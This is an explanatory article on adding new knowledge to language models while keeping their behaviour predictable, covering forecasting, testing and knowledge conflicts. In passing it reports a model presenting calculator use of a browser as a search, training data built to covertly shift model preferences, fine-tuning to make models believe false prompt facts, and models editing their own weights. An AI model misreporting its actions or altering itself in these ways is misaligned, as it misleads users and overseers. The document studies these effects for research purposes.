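# Adding new knowledge to AI systems while keeping their behaviour predictable

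## What it means to integrate new knowledge, and why predictions depend on it

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an AI system can keep learning after its first training without losing what it already knows. An *update* is any deliberate change to what a system knows, whether engineers make it in the system's internal numbers, its instructions or a database it reads. After a successful update, the system has the new knowledge, keeps the old knowledge that is still true, draws the right conclusions from both, and otherwise behaves as it did before.

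If an online shop uses a language model as its customer-service assistant and cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14, the assistant should start quoting 14 days. It should also tell a customer who bought a coat 20 days ago that it is too late to return it. It should still give the right steps for resetting a password, and its tone, its refusal to read out card numbers and its practice of passing complaints to a human should not change.

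Much of the research covers only part of this. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes one established goal for language models as renewing outdated facts while retaining those that time does not change. That goal covers the facts themselves, but not what follows from them or the tone of the answers. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system can change and still be stable, and that a change does harm only if it damages an ability that still applies or that someone may need again. By that standard, the assistant loses nothing when it stops quoting 30 days to new customers, though it may well need the old figure for a coat bought before the rule changed.

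### Weights and context

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. It stores what it has learned in its *weights*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, defines a weight as the strength of a connection between two of the network's nodes. Training adjusts these strengths when the model makes mistakes.

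No single weight contains a readable fact such as "returns: 30 days". It is easier to estimate how much knowledge the weights hold in total than where they hold it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites two estimates, about 2 and about 3.6 bits of knowledge per weight, which come to between 2 and 3.6 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights. It also cites studies that trace single facts to particular neurons and edit them there. However, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) reports that Augenstein's own group could remove most of the neurons in the layers where earlier researchers had placed the knowledge without significantly changing the model's predictions. So anyone who alters weights to change a fact does so while researchers still disagree about where facts are stored.

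The *context* is the text a model receives when it answers: the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents fetched by a search step. If the shop pastes its new policy into the instructions, the assistant can quote 14 days without any change to its weights. Chatbots that appear to remember a user work this way too. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, explains that a released model's weights stay fixed and that the chatbot reads its notes on the user from a separate database.

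The weights may then still hold 30 days while the context gives 14, and the answer does not reliably follow the context. Augenstein's group assembled questions about facts that never change, facts that change over time and facts in dispute, and gave models text that contradicted what they had learned. The text swayed answers about fixed facts more than answers about changing ones, even though changing facts are the ones that need updating. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) adds that the phrasing of a question, or unrelated prose in the prompt, can substantially alter how much a model relies on memorised knowledge.

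### Ways of changing the weights

*Pre-training* is the first stage, in which a model spends weeks or months learning to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. A pre-trained model will complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". *Fine-tuning* is further training of that model on a smaller body of material. The shop might fine-tune on two thousand sample conversations in which the assistant applies the 14-day rule.

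An *adapter* is a small set of weights that engineers add to a model and train while leaving the original weights unchanged. The best-known kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights (about 16.8 million), engineers might train two smaller grids, one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096, and add their product to the original. The two smaller grids contain 65,536 weights in total, 0.4% of the number in the original. Transformer compares this to a sticky note in a cookbook, which works for amending a recipe but not for turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

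*Distillation* trains one model to match the output probabilities of another. If the older model gives "Paris" 95% and "Lyon" 2%, the newer one is trained to match both probabilities, not just to answer "Paris". Developers use distillation to train a small model to imitate a large one, and to keep an updated model close to its earlier version.

That last use needs a measure of closeness, and the usual one is *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which expresses how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

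$$KL(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose the old model answered a question "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, and the updated model gives 0.6 and 0.4. With the old model as P and the new one as Q, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23; two identical distributions would give zero. (Swapping P and Q gives 0.31, so the order matters.) A test that recorded only the likelier answer would show no change, because both versions still favour "yes", but a user who asks ten times should now expect about four "no"s instead of one.

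### Who relies on predictions

Hardly anyone checks every answer a system gives. People rely instead on *behavioural predictions*, which are expectations of what the system will do in a given kind of situation. A careful developer writes these down with probabilities so they can be scored later. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates why such predictions matter separately from quality. It describes six imaginary self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is, another's depend on fog, and the failures of two others follow no simple pattern. A passenger who knows the route and the weather can decline the trips on which the first two would fail, but can't tell which trips to decline with the erratic pair. The paper links trust, legal liability and human control to this ability to predict failures. Liability,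 for instance, depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm.

Safety teams record their predictions in formal documents such as safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats retraining, refreshed data and new tools as changes that can each invalidate existing evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots, says approval can lapse even when nothing has visibly broken. The triggers it lists include fine-tuning, a recalibrated sensor and a new group of users. Under its approach, a minor change may need only targeted tests rather than full recertification, provided somebody has analysed what the change could affect.

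Ordinary users have no such documents and rely on habits that are slow to change. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people carried their expectations of an AI from one task into the next. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites evidence that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that even an update that makes the AI more accurate can lower the combined performance of the human and the AI, because the new version makes errors where people had learned to rely on it. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* describes a user study that showed this effect, in which team performance fell after an update at cycle 75 broke the pattern participants had learned.

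Evidence about the old version therefore supports a claim about the new one only if we also assume that the update changed nothing the result depends on. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that this assumption is easy to miss because people call both what a developer tested and what a customer runs "the model". How hard the assumption is to justify depends on the update. If the shop edits one line of a database that the assistant consults only for returns, we can reasonably suppose that the password instructions survive. But if the shop fine-tunes all the weights, every answer is computed with changed weights, and nobody can rule out a change to the password instructions just by looking.

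A steady average score does not establish the premise either. Write δ for the change in the score on a single test item. The mean of δ is the net change, and the mean of its absolute value is what Reynolds, following earlier work, calls item instability. If 50 items out of 100 improve by 0.20 and the other 50 worsen by 0.20, the net change is zero and the instability is 0.20. A similar pattern appears in one released dataset, where researchers had added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median size of the net change was 0.0068 and the median instability was 0.0678, about ten times as large. These results show that scores on individual items can change considerably while the average stays nearly flat. They can't be used to estimate how often model updates have this effect, because the researchers changed the questions and not the models, and the comparisons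 overlap.

### Three ways an update defeats prediction

The most familiar failure is *loss*. After the shop trains its assistant on the new returns policy, the assistant starts giving customers the wrong steps for resetting a password. When the loss is sharp, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

Some knowledge that a model seems to have lost is still there, but the model fails to retrieve it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, trained models on a series of classification tasks, then froze the body of each network and retrained only its output layer. Where the original training had used distillation or replay (mixing old examples into the new material), this closed 96–99% of the performance gap with a model trained on all the tasks together. After plain fine-tuning on one task after another, it closed only about three quarters of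 the gap. The models in the main comparisons had fewer than a billion weights, so the proportions may not hold for large ones. The distinction doesn't help a customer, who gets a wrong answer either way, but it matters a lot to whoever has to repair the system.

*Incomplete integration* occurs when a system learns a new fact but not what follows from it. For example, the assistant correctly states the 14-day return limit but, two messages later, accepts the return of a coat bought 20 days ago. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) describes a very simple case, in which models trained on "A is B" do not automatically answer "B is A".

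*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) provides the best evidence that this problem is rooted in how models store facts. The researchers followed 230 facts, such as the capital of France, through 105 saved stages in the training of a 7-billion-weight model. They asked about each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If the model kept each fact in one shared place, it should be able to retrieve a fact it knew in one format in any other format it had already mastered. In 47.9% of the 1,031 pairs of fact and format that could test this, the model failed to retrieve the fact when expected. A 32-billion-weight model did no better, at 50.3%. In related models, the researchers found small groups of components that served one fact in one format. In a representative case, disabling such a group cut accuracy on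 its own pairing by 29–89% and changed accuracy on everything else by 8% or less. These experiments concern how models first acquire facts, not how they take in corrections, but Elhelo and colleagues note that an edit aimed at one format may leave the others unchanged. A shop that checks the new policy with a single open question therefore learns little about how the model will answer in other formats.

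*Side effects* are changes in behaviour that the update was not meant to cause. For example, after the returns training, the assistant starts reading out order details to callers who have not proved who they are, even though the training did not cover identity checks. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists the general problem as a risk of updating: fine-tuning a model for one task may change what it refuses to do elsewhere. Hou and colleagues cite TRACE, a benchmark for models that have already had safety training. Learning its sequence of new tasks eroded the models' general ability, instruction-following and safety behaviour.

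Side effects and loss overlap, and one could fairly describe a weakened refusal as forgotten safety training. In practice, they differ in how a tester would find them. Re-running the old knowledge tests will usually reveal a lost fact, but it won't reveal a lapse in checking identity unless someone wrote a test for that before a returns policy changed.

### The stability-plasticity dilemma

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) defines stability as the ability to retain performance on earlier tasks and plasticity as the ability to learn from new data. The two conflict because the changes that let a system learn something new can overwrite what it learned before, and preventing those changes also prevents new learning. Meinert and colleagues credit Gail Carpenter and Stephen Grossberg with the classic description of this dilemma, and *The Embodied Brain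 of SOVEREIGN2* notes that it had been raised before anyone stated the problem of catastrophic forgetting.

The less famous side of it is entrenchment, in which early learning sets so hard that later learning cannot shift it. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, explain how this arises in older networks. Each unit there produces an output y between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve, and training scales every correction by the slope of the curve, y(1 − y). At an output of 0.5 the slope is 0.25. At 0.99 it is about 0.01, so a unit that is firmly wrong receives a twenty-fifth of the correction that an undecided unit would get for the same error. A known remedy adds a small constant to the slope. With a constant of 0.1, the network in their experiments showed no advantage for early-learned items; with a constant of zero the advantage came back, and catastrophic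 forgetting was much milder. One setting had moved the network from one failure toward the other. (An earlier study had found the early advantage even with the remedy in place, perhaps because its training set was different.)

The trade-off persists in newer language models, but whether it appears depends on where it is measured. Kim and colleagues correlated stability with plasticity across ten networks. In the networks' internal representations, the correlation averaged −0.74 and was negative in all 150 variants of the analysis, though these variants are related and so provide less evidence than 150 independent tests would. In the output, which users see, the correlation averaged −0.13 and its sign varied from network to network.

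The conflict also occurs outside neural networks. Meinert and colleagues cite work showing it in systems that only keep a table of estimates, where tracking current conditions means overwriting old entries, and preserving those entries makes current estimates less accurate. They also list simple ways to avoid the conflict. A developer can replay all past experience at every update or keep a separate model for every task, but the storage and computing power required then grow without limit.

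The developer can also stop updating the assistant. This preserves predictability in a narrow sense, because the prediction that the shop's assistant will quote 30 days stays sound as long as nobody changes the assistant. But it stopped quoting the correct period on the day the shop changed its policy, so anyone who had predicted a correct answer was wrong from then on.

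## Recording what the system is expected to do before the update

Before updating a system, developers should write down how the old version behaves and how they expect the new one to behave. Without the record of the old version, nobody can tell later whether a wrong answer is new. The forecast is needed to judge whether the developers understood their own update, because almost any result is easy to explain after seeing it.

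Take an invented railway company whose assistant answers passengers' questions. The assistant must learn that refunds now begin at 30 minutes' delay, not 60. The staff have 1,000 test cases, each with a passenger's question, its setting and the right answer. (All the railway's figures are invented too.)

### What a forecast has to state

"The assistant will handle refunds well" is too vague to score. A usable forecast would be a 0.85 probability that version 5 of the assistant, working from the June instructions, will offer a refund to a web-chat passenger who arrived 40 minutes late and doesn't mention the rule.

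*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives this a general form. It describes each use of an AI by an instance *i* (the particular task), a system *s* and a user *u*. The outcome is a measure of validity, *V*, which can stand for correctness, safety or anything else the forecaster cares about. A forecast is then an estimate of

$$\hat{p}(V \mid i, s, u)$$

or how likely each value of *V* is, given that task, system and user.

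*V* leaves out most of what the system does. A passenger in a self-driving car wants to know whether it will arrive safily, and doesn't need to predict every turn of the wheel. Similarly, the railway needs to predict the refund decision but not the wording of the reply. One convenient choice is to set *V* to 1 if the assistant opens the refund form when it should. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends checking actions this way when an assistant works in several languages, because the test then doesn't depend on how the reply is phrased.

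The same paper calls for new tests after any change to the prompt, the knowledge base, the tools or the model, so a forecast should name the version of each. The user matters as well. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of customer-service assistants with simulated customers, varies how customers talk and how they react to a refusal. In five of its 132 policy cases, the correct action depends on whether the customer keeps insisting, so a forecast about a polite passenger may not hold for one who argues.

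A system can be predictable without being good. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a hypothetical program that sends complaints to one of five departments and always picks a wrong one. Its accuracy is zero, but anyone can predict every failure. A developer wants a wide *validity envelope*, a set of conditions in which the system does well enough and forecasts about it are accurate enough. The railway could let the assistant decide refunds inside that envelope and pass other claims to staff.

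### Scoring the forecasts

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, events given 90% happen about 90% of the time, and so on. The *Brier score* measures the accuracy of a set of forecasts as the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(f_t - o_t)^2$$

Here *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose the online shop with the new 14-day returns rule had made four forecasts about its assistant:

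| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes 14 days when asked | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| Rejects the coat bought 20 days ago | 0.70 | 0 | 0.4900 |
| Gives the right password steps | 0.98 | 1 | 0.0004 |
| Passes a complaint to a human | 0.90 | 1 | 0.0100 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.5029, and the Brier score, which is their average, is about 0.126. Nearly all of it comes from the prediction about the coat. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25.

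Four forecasts are far too few to test calibration. A good forecaster can also score well above zero. If an event really has a 70% chance and the forecaster says 70%, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, and no other forecast would have a better expected score.

### Who or what can make the forecast

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* lists people, the system itself and a separate predictive model as possible forecasters. In experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux that the paper describes, ordinary users judged an AI as they would judge a person. They distrusted it after one slip on a question they thought easy and trusted it too much after one success on a hard question. Their forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.25, no better than saying 50% every time, against 0.15 for a calibrated predictor. The railway's engineers ought to do better because they have test results,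 but they should score their forecasts to check.

A system's own confidence can help predict whether it will succeed. On data-formatting tasks, four versions of GPT-3 forecast their own success with Brier scores between 0.096 and 0.122, slightly better than a separate statistical model's 0.125 to 0.144. However, the statistical model could be used without running GPT-3. By rejecting tasks to which the statistical model gave less than a 1% chance of success, the researchers avoided 46% of failures and lost 1.5% of correct answers.

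Self-forecasts become harder to trust when training changes the system. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to describe how readily they agree. The descriptions improved, but the training also changed how readily the models agreed. The change was largest in a Llama model, whose description after training partly matched its earlier behaviour.

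Statistical models predict better when they include information about each task. In a competition between virtual agents, forecasts based on the overall success rate had a Brier score of 0.248. Using each agent's own success rate lowered the score to 0.176, and adding three features of the task, such as the distance to the reward, lowered it to 0.154. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) goes further by rating tasks on 18 scales of what they demand, and its predictor also works on new tasks and benchmarks.

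The forecaster can also be another language model. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained small models to read one record of a system's reasoning and forecast how likely it was to give the same answer again. A second task was to forecast how the answer would change if parts of the question were removed. The trained forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same text and used, by estimate, less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. But each was trained on thousands of runs of one model, so the railway would need to recheck such a forecaster after an update.

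All these forecasters learn from an existing system, but the new version may not exist before an update. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to forecast side effects from the training material alone. Without training the model, they averaged its internal activity over that material and added the average to its activity while it answered test questions. The material looked harmless but was designed to shift the model's preferences. One model named the panda as its favourite animal 13.4% of the time before training and 30.0% after, against a forecast of 25.8%. Other forecasts were far off. A preference for Ronald Reagan rose from 9.4% to 98.4%, against a forecast of 22.0%, and a preference for New York fell from 75.8% to 3.4%, when the forecast was a rise to 83.0%. The researchers also reported the best result across a range of settings, and a developer who had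 to choose one setting in advance might not match it.

Forecasting gets easier once the new version exists but has not yet been released. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write another. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies and used the counts to forecast the rates for GPT-5.4 in real use. They compared this simulation with a method that takes much less work, which is to assume that every rate will stay the same. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 rates, but its average score was no better. It was closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A sensible first forecast for the railway is therefore that nothing will change, and a more elaborate forecast needs to beat it on the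 cases that do change.

### Sorting the cases

The railway's staff can't forecast what an update will change until they know what it *should* change. To help work this out, they can draw on research on editing facts in language models. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) sets out six tests, illustrated by adding a new sibling for the musician Prince. Four cover facts that should change with the edit. The model should now list Prince as the new sibling's sibling, its answer about the professions of Prince's siblings may change, and it should include the new sibling when asked about the siblings of "Prince Roger Nelson" or "the founder of Paisley Park Records". The other two check that the model still lists Prince's existing siblings and still names the same mother.

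The railway's version of this has four groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Should change directly | "How late must my train be for a refund?" |
| Should change because it follows from the new rule | "I got in 40 minutes late. Can I claim?" |
| Should stay the same | "Can I take a bicycle on the 8:15?" |
| Conduct that should never change | Refusing to reveal another passenger's bookings |

The safest way to sort the cases is to work out the right answer to each under the old rule and again under the new one. Sorting by subject would misplace some of them. A passenger who arrived 20 minutes late gets no refund under either rule, and one who arrived 70 minutes late gets a refund under both, so these cases belong with the bicycle questions even though they are about refunds. They are among the most useful in that group because they would expose an assistant that had learned to approve every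 claim. Dates also matter, because if the new rule covers only journeys from 1 June, a 40-minute delay on 31 May still earns no refund.

Conduct includes honesty, refusals and handing over to a person. Among the customer service cases in *PersonaChatBench*, 34 require the assistant to pass the customer to a manager, 10 require it to check the customer's identity first, and 12 involve a customer whose memory is wrong and contradicted by the record. Staff should record conduct as a rule, not as a fixed reply. For example, both the old and new assistants should refuse claims that the rules exclude, even though the old one was right to refuse a claim for a 40-minute delay and the new one would be wrong to.

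Of the railway's 1,000 cases, 100 cover the refund rule directly and 100 cover its consequences. In the remaining 800, which include the conduct cases, the right answer stays the same. The old version gets 720 of these 800 right. The staff forecast that the new version will still get 98% of those 720 right, or about 706. The other 14 or so would be *negative flips*, cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong.

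A steady total can hide such losses, so the staff need the result for each case. The conduct cases also need a separate, stricter forecast, because 14 disclosures of other people's bookings would be much more serious than 14 wrong answers about bicycles.

The staff could split the 98% forecast by subject. Forecasting 99.5% for 600 cases on unrelated subjects and 90.5% for 120 that mention delays or refunds still averages 98%, and it shows them where to look for damage. They also need to know how much the old version's answers vary without an update. If it answers a question correctly 90% of the time, one rerun in ten will go wrong anyway. Levy and colleagues ran each question ten times to measure this variation, and the railway could do the same before it changes anything.

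### What the test cases leave out

*CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service assistants, lists every branch of a new policy and generates a test case for each. It warns that a large number of cases doesn't guarantee good coverage of the branches. If all 100 of the railway's consequence cases involved single tickets, for example, they would not test season tickets or missed connections. Cohen and colleagues limited their tests to facts within two steps of the edit. Even a careful set of cases has limits, and behaviour outside the tested conditions is a harder problem.

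A random sample of real conversations shows how often common failures occur, but will usually miss rare ones. Suppose one conversation in 20,000 involves someone trying to find out where a former partner is travelling. A random sample of 1,000 conversations has about a 5% chance of containing one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a similar limit for the replay method, which can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

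The staff therefore have to write some test cases for situations where failure would be costly, even if those situations rarely arise. If a wrong answer about bicycles costs £2 and happens 2,000 times in 100,000 conversations, the total is £4,000. Five disclosures of a passenger's movements at £50,000 each would cost £250,000. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (Zhou, 2026) sets out separate tests for six kinds of risk, including factual errors, privacy breaches and advice outside the product's purpose. For example, an assistant for clinical researchers should decline to recommend a treatment even if its recommendation would be correct.

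Cases chosen because a failure would be serious are a poor guide to how often failures occur. Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of forbidden content whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Prompts selected for having caused trouble before predicted the direction of change in 7 of 13 cases, while replaying ordinary conversations predicted it in 12. The railway should keep its random cases separate from its high-stakes ones and never average their results.

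The Brier score also barely changes when a forecast about a rare event is wrong. The worst forecast by Williams and colleagues was for how often a model would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. This 21-fold error adds only about 0.0000001 to the expected Brier score. For rare failures, the ratio of the two rates is a better measure, and Williams and colleagues used it.

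### Fixing the record in advance

Once the cases and forecasts are ready, the staff should freeze them and the marking method. *CARE* freezes its cases so that every candidate version faces the same ones. Williams and colleagues fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, though they had improved their method after the model's release.

*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (Chan, 2024) proposes testing how well developers can predict a system's behaviour. A developer would see the results of one set of tests and predict the results of a second set that it cannot run. Poor predictions would suggest that the developer doesn't know how far its test results apply elsewhere. Chan concedes that running more tests might be simpler, and that people may all be so bad at these predictions that the results wouldn't distinguish between them.

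Overestimating a system's safety usually does more harm than underestimating it, so a regulator might penalise overestimates more heavily. But this would give forecasters a reason to be pessimistic about everything. The railway's staff could forecast that only 80% of the 720 answers will survive the update, and look prudent whatever happens. Chan suggests judging the reasoning behind each forecast as well as the number, and checking whether a forecaster repeatedly errs in the same direction.

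## Choosing where the new knowledge will be kept

The railway's staff still have to decide where to put the 30-minute refund rule. They could type it into the assistant's instructions in a minute, wait months for someone to train a new model from scratch, or choose one of several options in between. Roughly speaking, a deeper change can disturb more of the assistant's other behaviour and is harder to undo.

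### Keeping it outside the weights

The option that changes the system least is to add the new rule to the assistant's instructions, or *prompt*. The model itself stays the same, so if the rule causes trouble, staff can undo the change completely by deleting it. However, the model has to process the text again in every conversation, so a rule book of 700 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) adds 70 million tokens over 100,000 conversations.

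The text also appears in conversations that have nothing to do with refunds, where it may do harm. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues that put an unrelated passage before each question. In more than 60% of cases, six models disregarded an answer they had learned. The railway's tests on bicycles are therefore worth running even when only one sentence of the text has changed.

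*Retrieval* keeps documents in a separate store. When a question arrives, a search program finds passages that look relevant and adds them to the context. The railway has to build and maintain the search index, but it can change the rule by replacing one page and undo the change by restoring the old one. A question about bicycles will rarely fetch the refund page, so fewer conversations are at risk. But the railway now has to predict how the search will behave as well as the model. If the search finds the new page for 95% of refund questions and the model follows it 90% of the time, only about 86% of the answers will be based on the page.

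A *lasting memory* is a store that the system adds to as it works, for example by noting a passenger's usual route. Some memories take the form of a *knowledge graph*, a network of entries joined by labelled links. Sarabadani and Tajvidiyan (2026), in *DYNA*, built one in which each entry is a dated event. The link between two events that happened at times *t₁* and *t₂* has the strength

$$w = e^{-\lambda |t_1 - t_2|}$$

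where λ sets how fast the link weakens with distance in time. If λ is 0.1 per day, events 10 days apart have a link of strength 0.37, and events 30 days apart one of 0.05. To answer a question, the system finds matching events and then wanders at random along the links, favouring strong ones, to collect what happened around the same time. With an 8-billion-weight model that never changed, this put events in order about 5% more accurately than ordinary retrieval and showed about 7% less forgetting than fine-tuning. Those are small gains for the extra machinery.

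Memory makes the assistant harder to predict because two passengers who ask the same question may get different answers. The assistant may also recall irrelevant material. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* criticises Claude's memory for tending to tie unrelated questions back to things like the user's job search. Staff can undo a bad entry by deleting it, provided they also find the later notes that relied on it. DYNA prunes entries that are old or have few links, so it could delete a refund rule that is still in force.

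### Keeping it in the weights

Engineers can train an adapter in hours on a single high-end graphics processor, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. They can undo the change by unloading the adapter, which leaves the original model intact. While the adapter is loaded, though, it helps compute every answer, including those unrelated to the new knowledge.

*Direct knowledge editing* skips training. A program looks for the weights that seem to hold a fact and overwrites them. This is quick for a single fact, and engineers can reverse it if they saved the old values, but it works only if the program finds the right weights.

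Small edits can also have large effects, so the number of weights changed is a poor guide to how much behaviour will change. In November 2026 Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues had the AI model GPT-6 Astra repair a much smaller model by changing 0.016% of its weights. The small model's score on a 500-problem maths test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), which appeared two weeks later, a model with 27 billion weights edited itself. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But the model withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions, and three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves. All these edits concerned skill at maths, so they don't show how well a model could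 insert a refund rule.

*Continued training* runs the ordinary training process again on new material and can alter every weight. It takes more computing time than an adapter, and the only dependable way to undo it is to restore a saved copy, which also loses everything learned since that copy was made. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem*, warn that repeated rounds gradually make a model less able to learn new material.

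*Full retraining* builds a new model from the old and new material together. It is the slowest and most expensive method, and nobody would use it to add a single refund rule. It also leaves the railway with a different model, so its old test results are little guide to how the new one will behave. Jiang and colleagues describe the dilemma this creates for firms that have adapted a general-purpose model to their own trade. They can stay on the old base model and accept its limits, or move to the new one and rebuild their specialised abilities.

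A customer who uses a model through a provider's service may not get to choose whether to keep it. AI Central noted that when Anthropic withdrew two Claude models from its service in June 2026, every application that named them had to switch to another model or stop working. A firm that holds its own copy of a model's weights can at least go back to that copy.

### When the supplied text contradicts the weights

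Suppose the assistant learned the 60-minute rule in training and its prompt now gives 30 minutes. Researchers call this a *knowledge conflict*, and for years they disagreed about which answer models usually give. Models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time in early experiments by Longpre and colleagues, but switched to the supplied text about 96% of the time in another early set by Xie and colleagues.

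Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to the quality of the text. Longpre's group swapped one name for another in an existing passage, so the rest of the passage still fitted the original name. Xie's group used fluent passages written to support the new answer.

To find out what else matters, Jeripity Venkata put 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, to five models. Each question came with a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director. In some runs the sentence simply preceded the question. In others the model had already answered from memory earlier in the conversation. A further test on 100 of the questions told the model to use its own knowledge and warned it that the document might contain errors. The figures are the share of answers that followed the false sentence:

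| Model | Sentence alone | After answering from memory | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

All five models essentially always complied when told to rely only on the document. So the instruction mattered most, at least for the first three models. How well known the fact was also mattered. After answering from memory, Claude changed its answer on 95% of the obscure facts but only 72% of the famous ones.

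The railway should therefore tell the assistant to use only the rules supplied, and it should supply them before the assistant's first answer, because an assistant that has already said "60 minutes" is more likely to stick to it. It should expect more trouble with an old rule that appears on thousands of web pages. The instruction also creates a risk, since an assistant that always follows its documents will follow a wrong or malicious one.

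The same instruction doesn't always have the same effect. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) also told models to answer from their own knowledge, and GPT-5.2 did far worse than GPT-5.5's 6% would suggest. It was 89.2% accurate when given a passage that agreed with its knowledge, 71.8% when the passage implausibly contradicted it and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. For example, an implausible passage might attribute the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party, and a plausible one to Mars's gravity. The two studies used different models and different material. *Task Matters* used whole passages on questions with more than one defensible answer, which are harder to dismiss than a single false sentence about a film and more like real company documents.

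Smaller changes of wording matter too. *Memory vs. Context?* gave 31 models a false statement, such as one about a country's capital, and asked about it in different ways. Replacing a plain question with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of..." shifted one model's reliance on memory by as much as 95 percentage points. Inserting about 128 tokens on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised one small model's use of the statement from 29% to 93%, but similar filler reduced it by up to 39 points in some other models. Replacing the bare statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it was the only change that increased its use in every model. The railway would therefore do better to explain its new rule in a paragraph than to state it in a line.

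The outcome varies this much because the network has no rule for which source to prefer. It computes the next word from the wording of the prompt, the supplied text and its weights together. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the result as depending on the relative strength of the supplied text and the weights, which researchers estimate by running the model with and without that text. A phrase like "of course" probably affects the result because it tends to introduce common knowledge in the training text. Developers can fine-tune a model on examples of conflict between the two sources, which works but is expensive and specific to the subject of the examples, or compare its answers with and without the supplied text, which makes every reply slower.

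Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, set a stricter test in November. A model had to treat a false fact in its prompt as something it had always known. An answer passed if it acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as the source. Before fine-tuning, 9% of Qwen3-8B's answers to simple questions passed. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on documents about many false facts, with each fact placed in a labelled slot in the prompt. On facts not used in training, the pass rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

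The original 9% understates how far an ordinary model will follow its prompt. In a separate test, untrained Qwen3-8B acted on the fact in 30% of its answers and usually said where the fact came from, which a railway might well prefer. Resistance to argument is a bigger concern, because passengers dispute refunds. When a user twice insisted that the fact was wrong, the new method held up less well than training a model on that one fact. At the chosen learning rate, the false facts affected answers only when they were in the slot, but at double that rate or more, the model began to assert them even when the slot was empty.

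### How an outside store goes wrong

A store outside the weights can't overwrite the password instructions, but it can fail in other ways. The simplest is that the search doesn't find the right page. If a passenger writes "We crawled in at ten past, am I owed anything?", a search that ranks pages by shared words may miss the rule on refunds for delays, because the question contains neither "refund" nor "delay".

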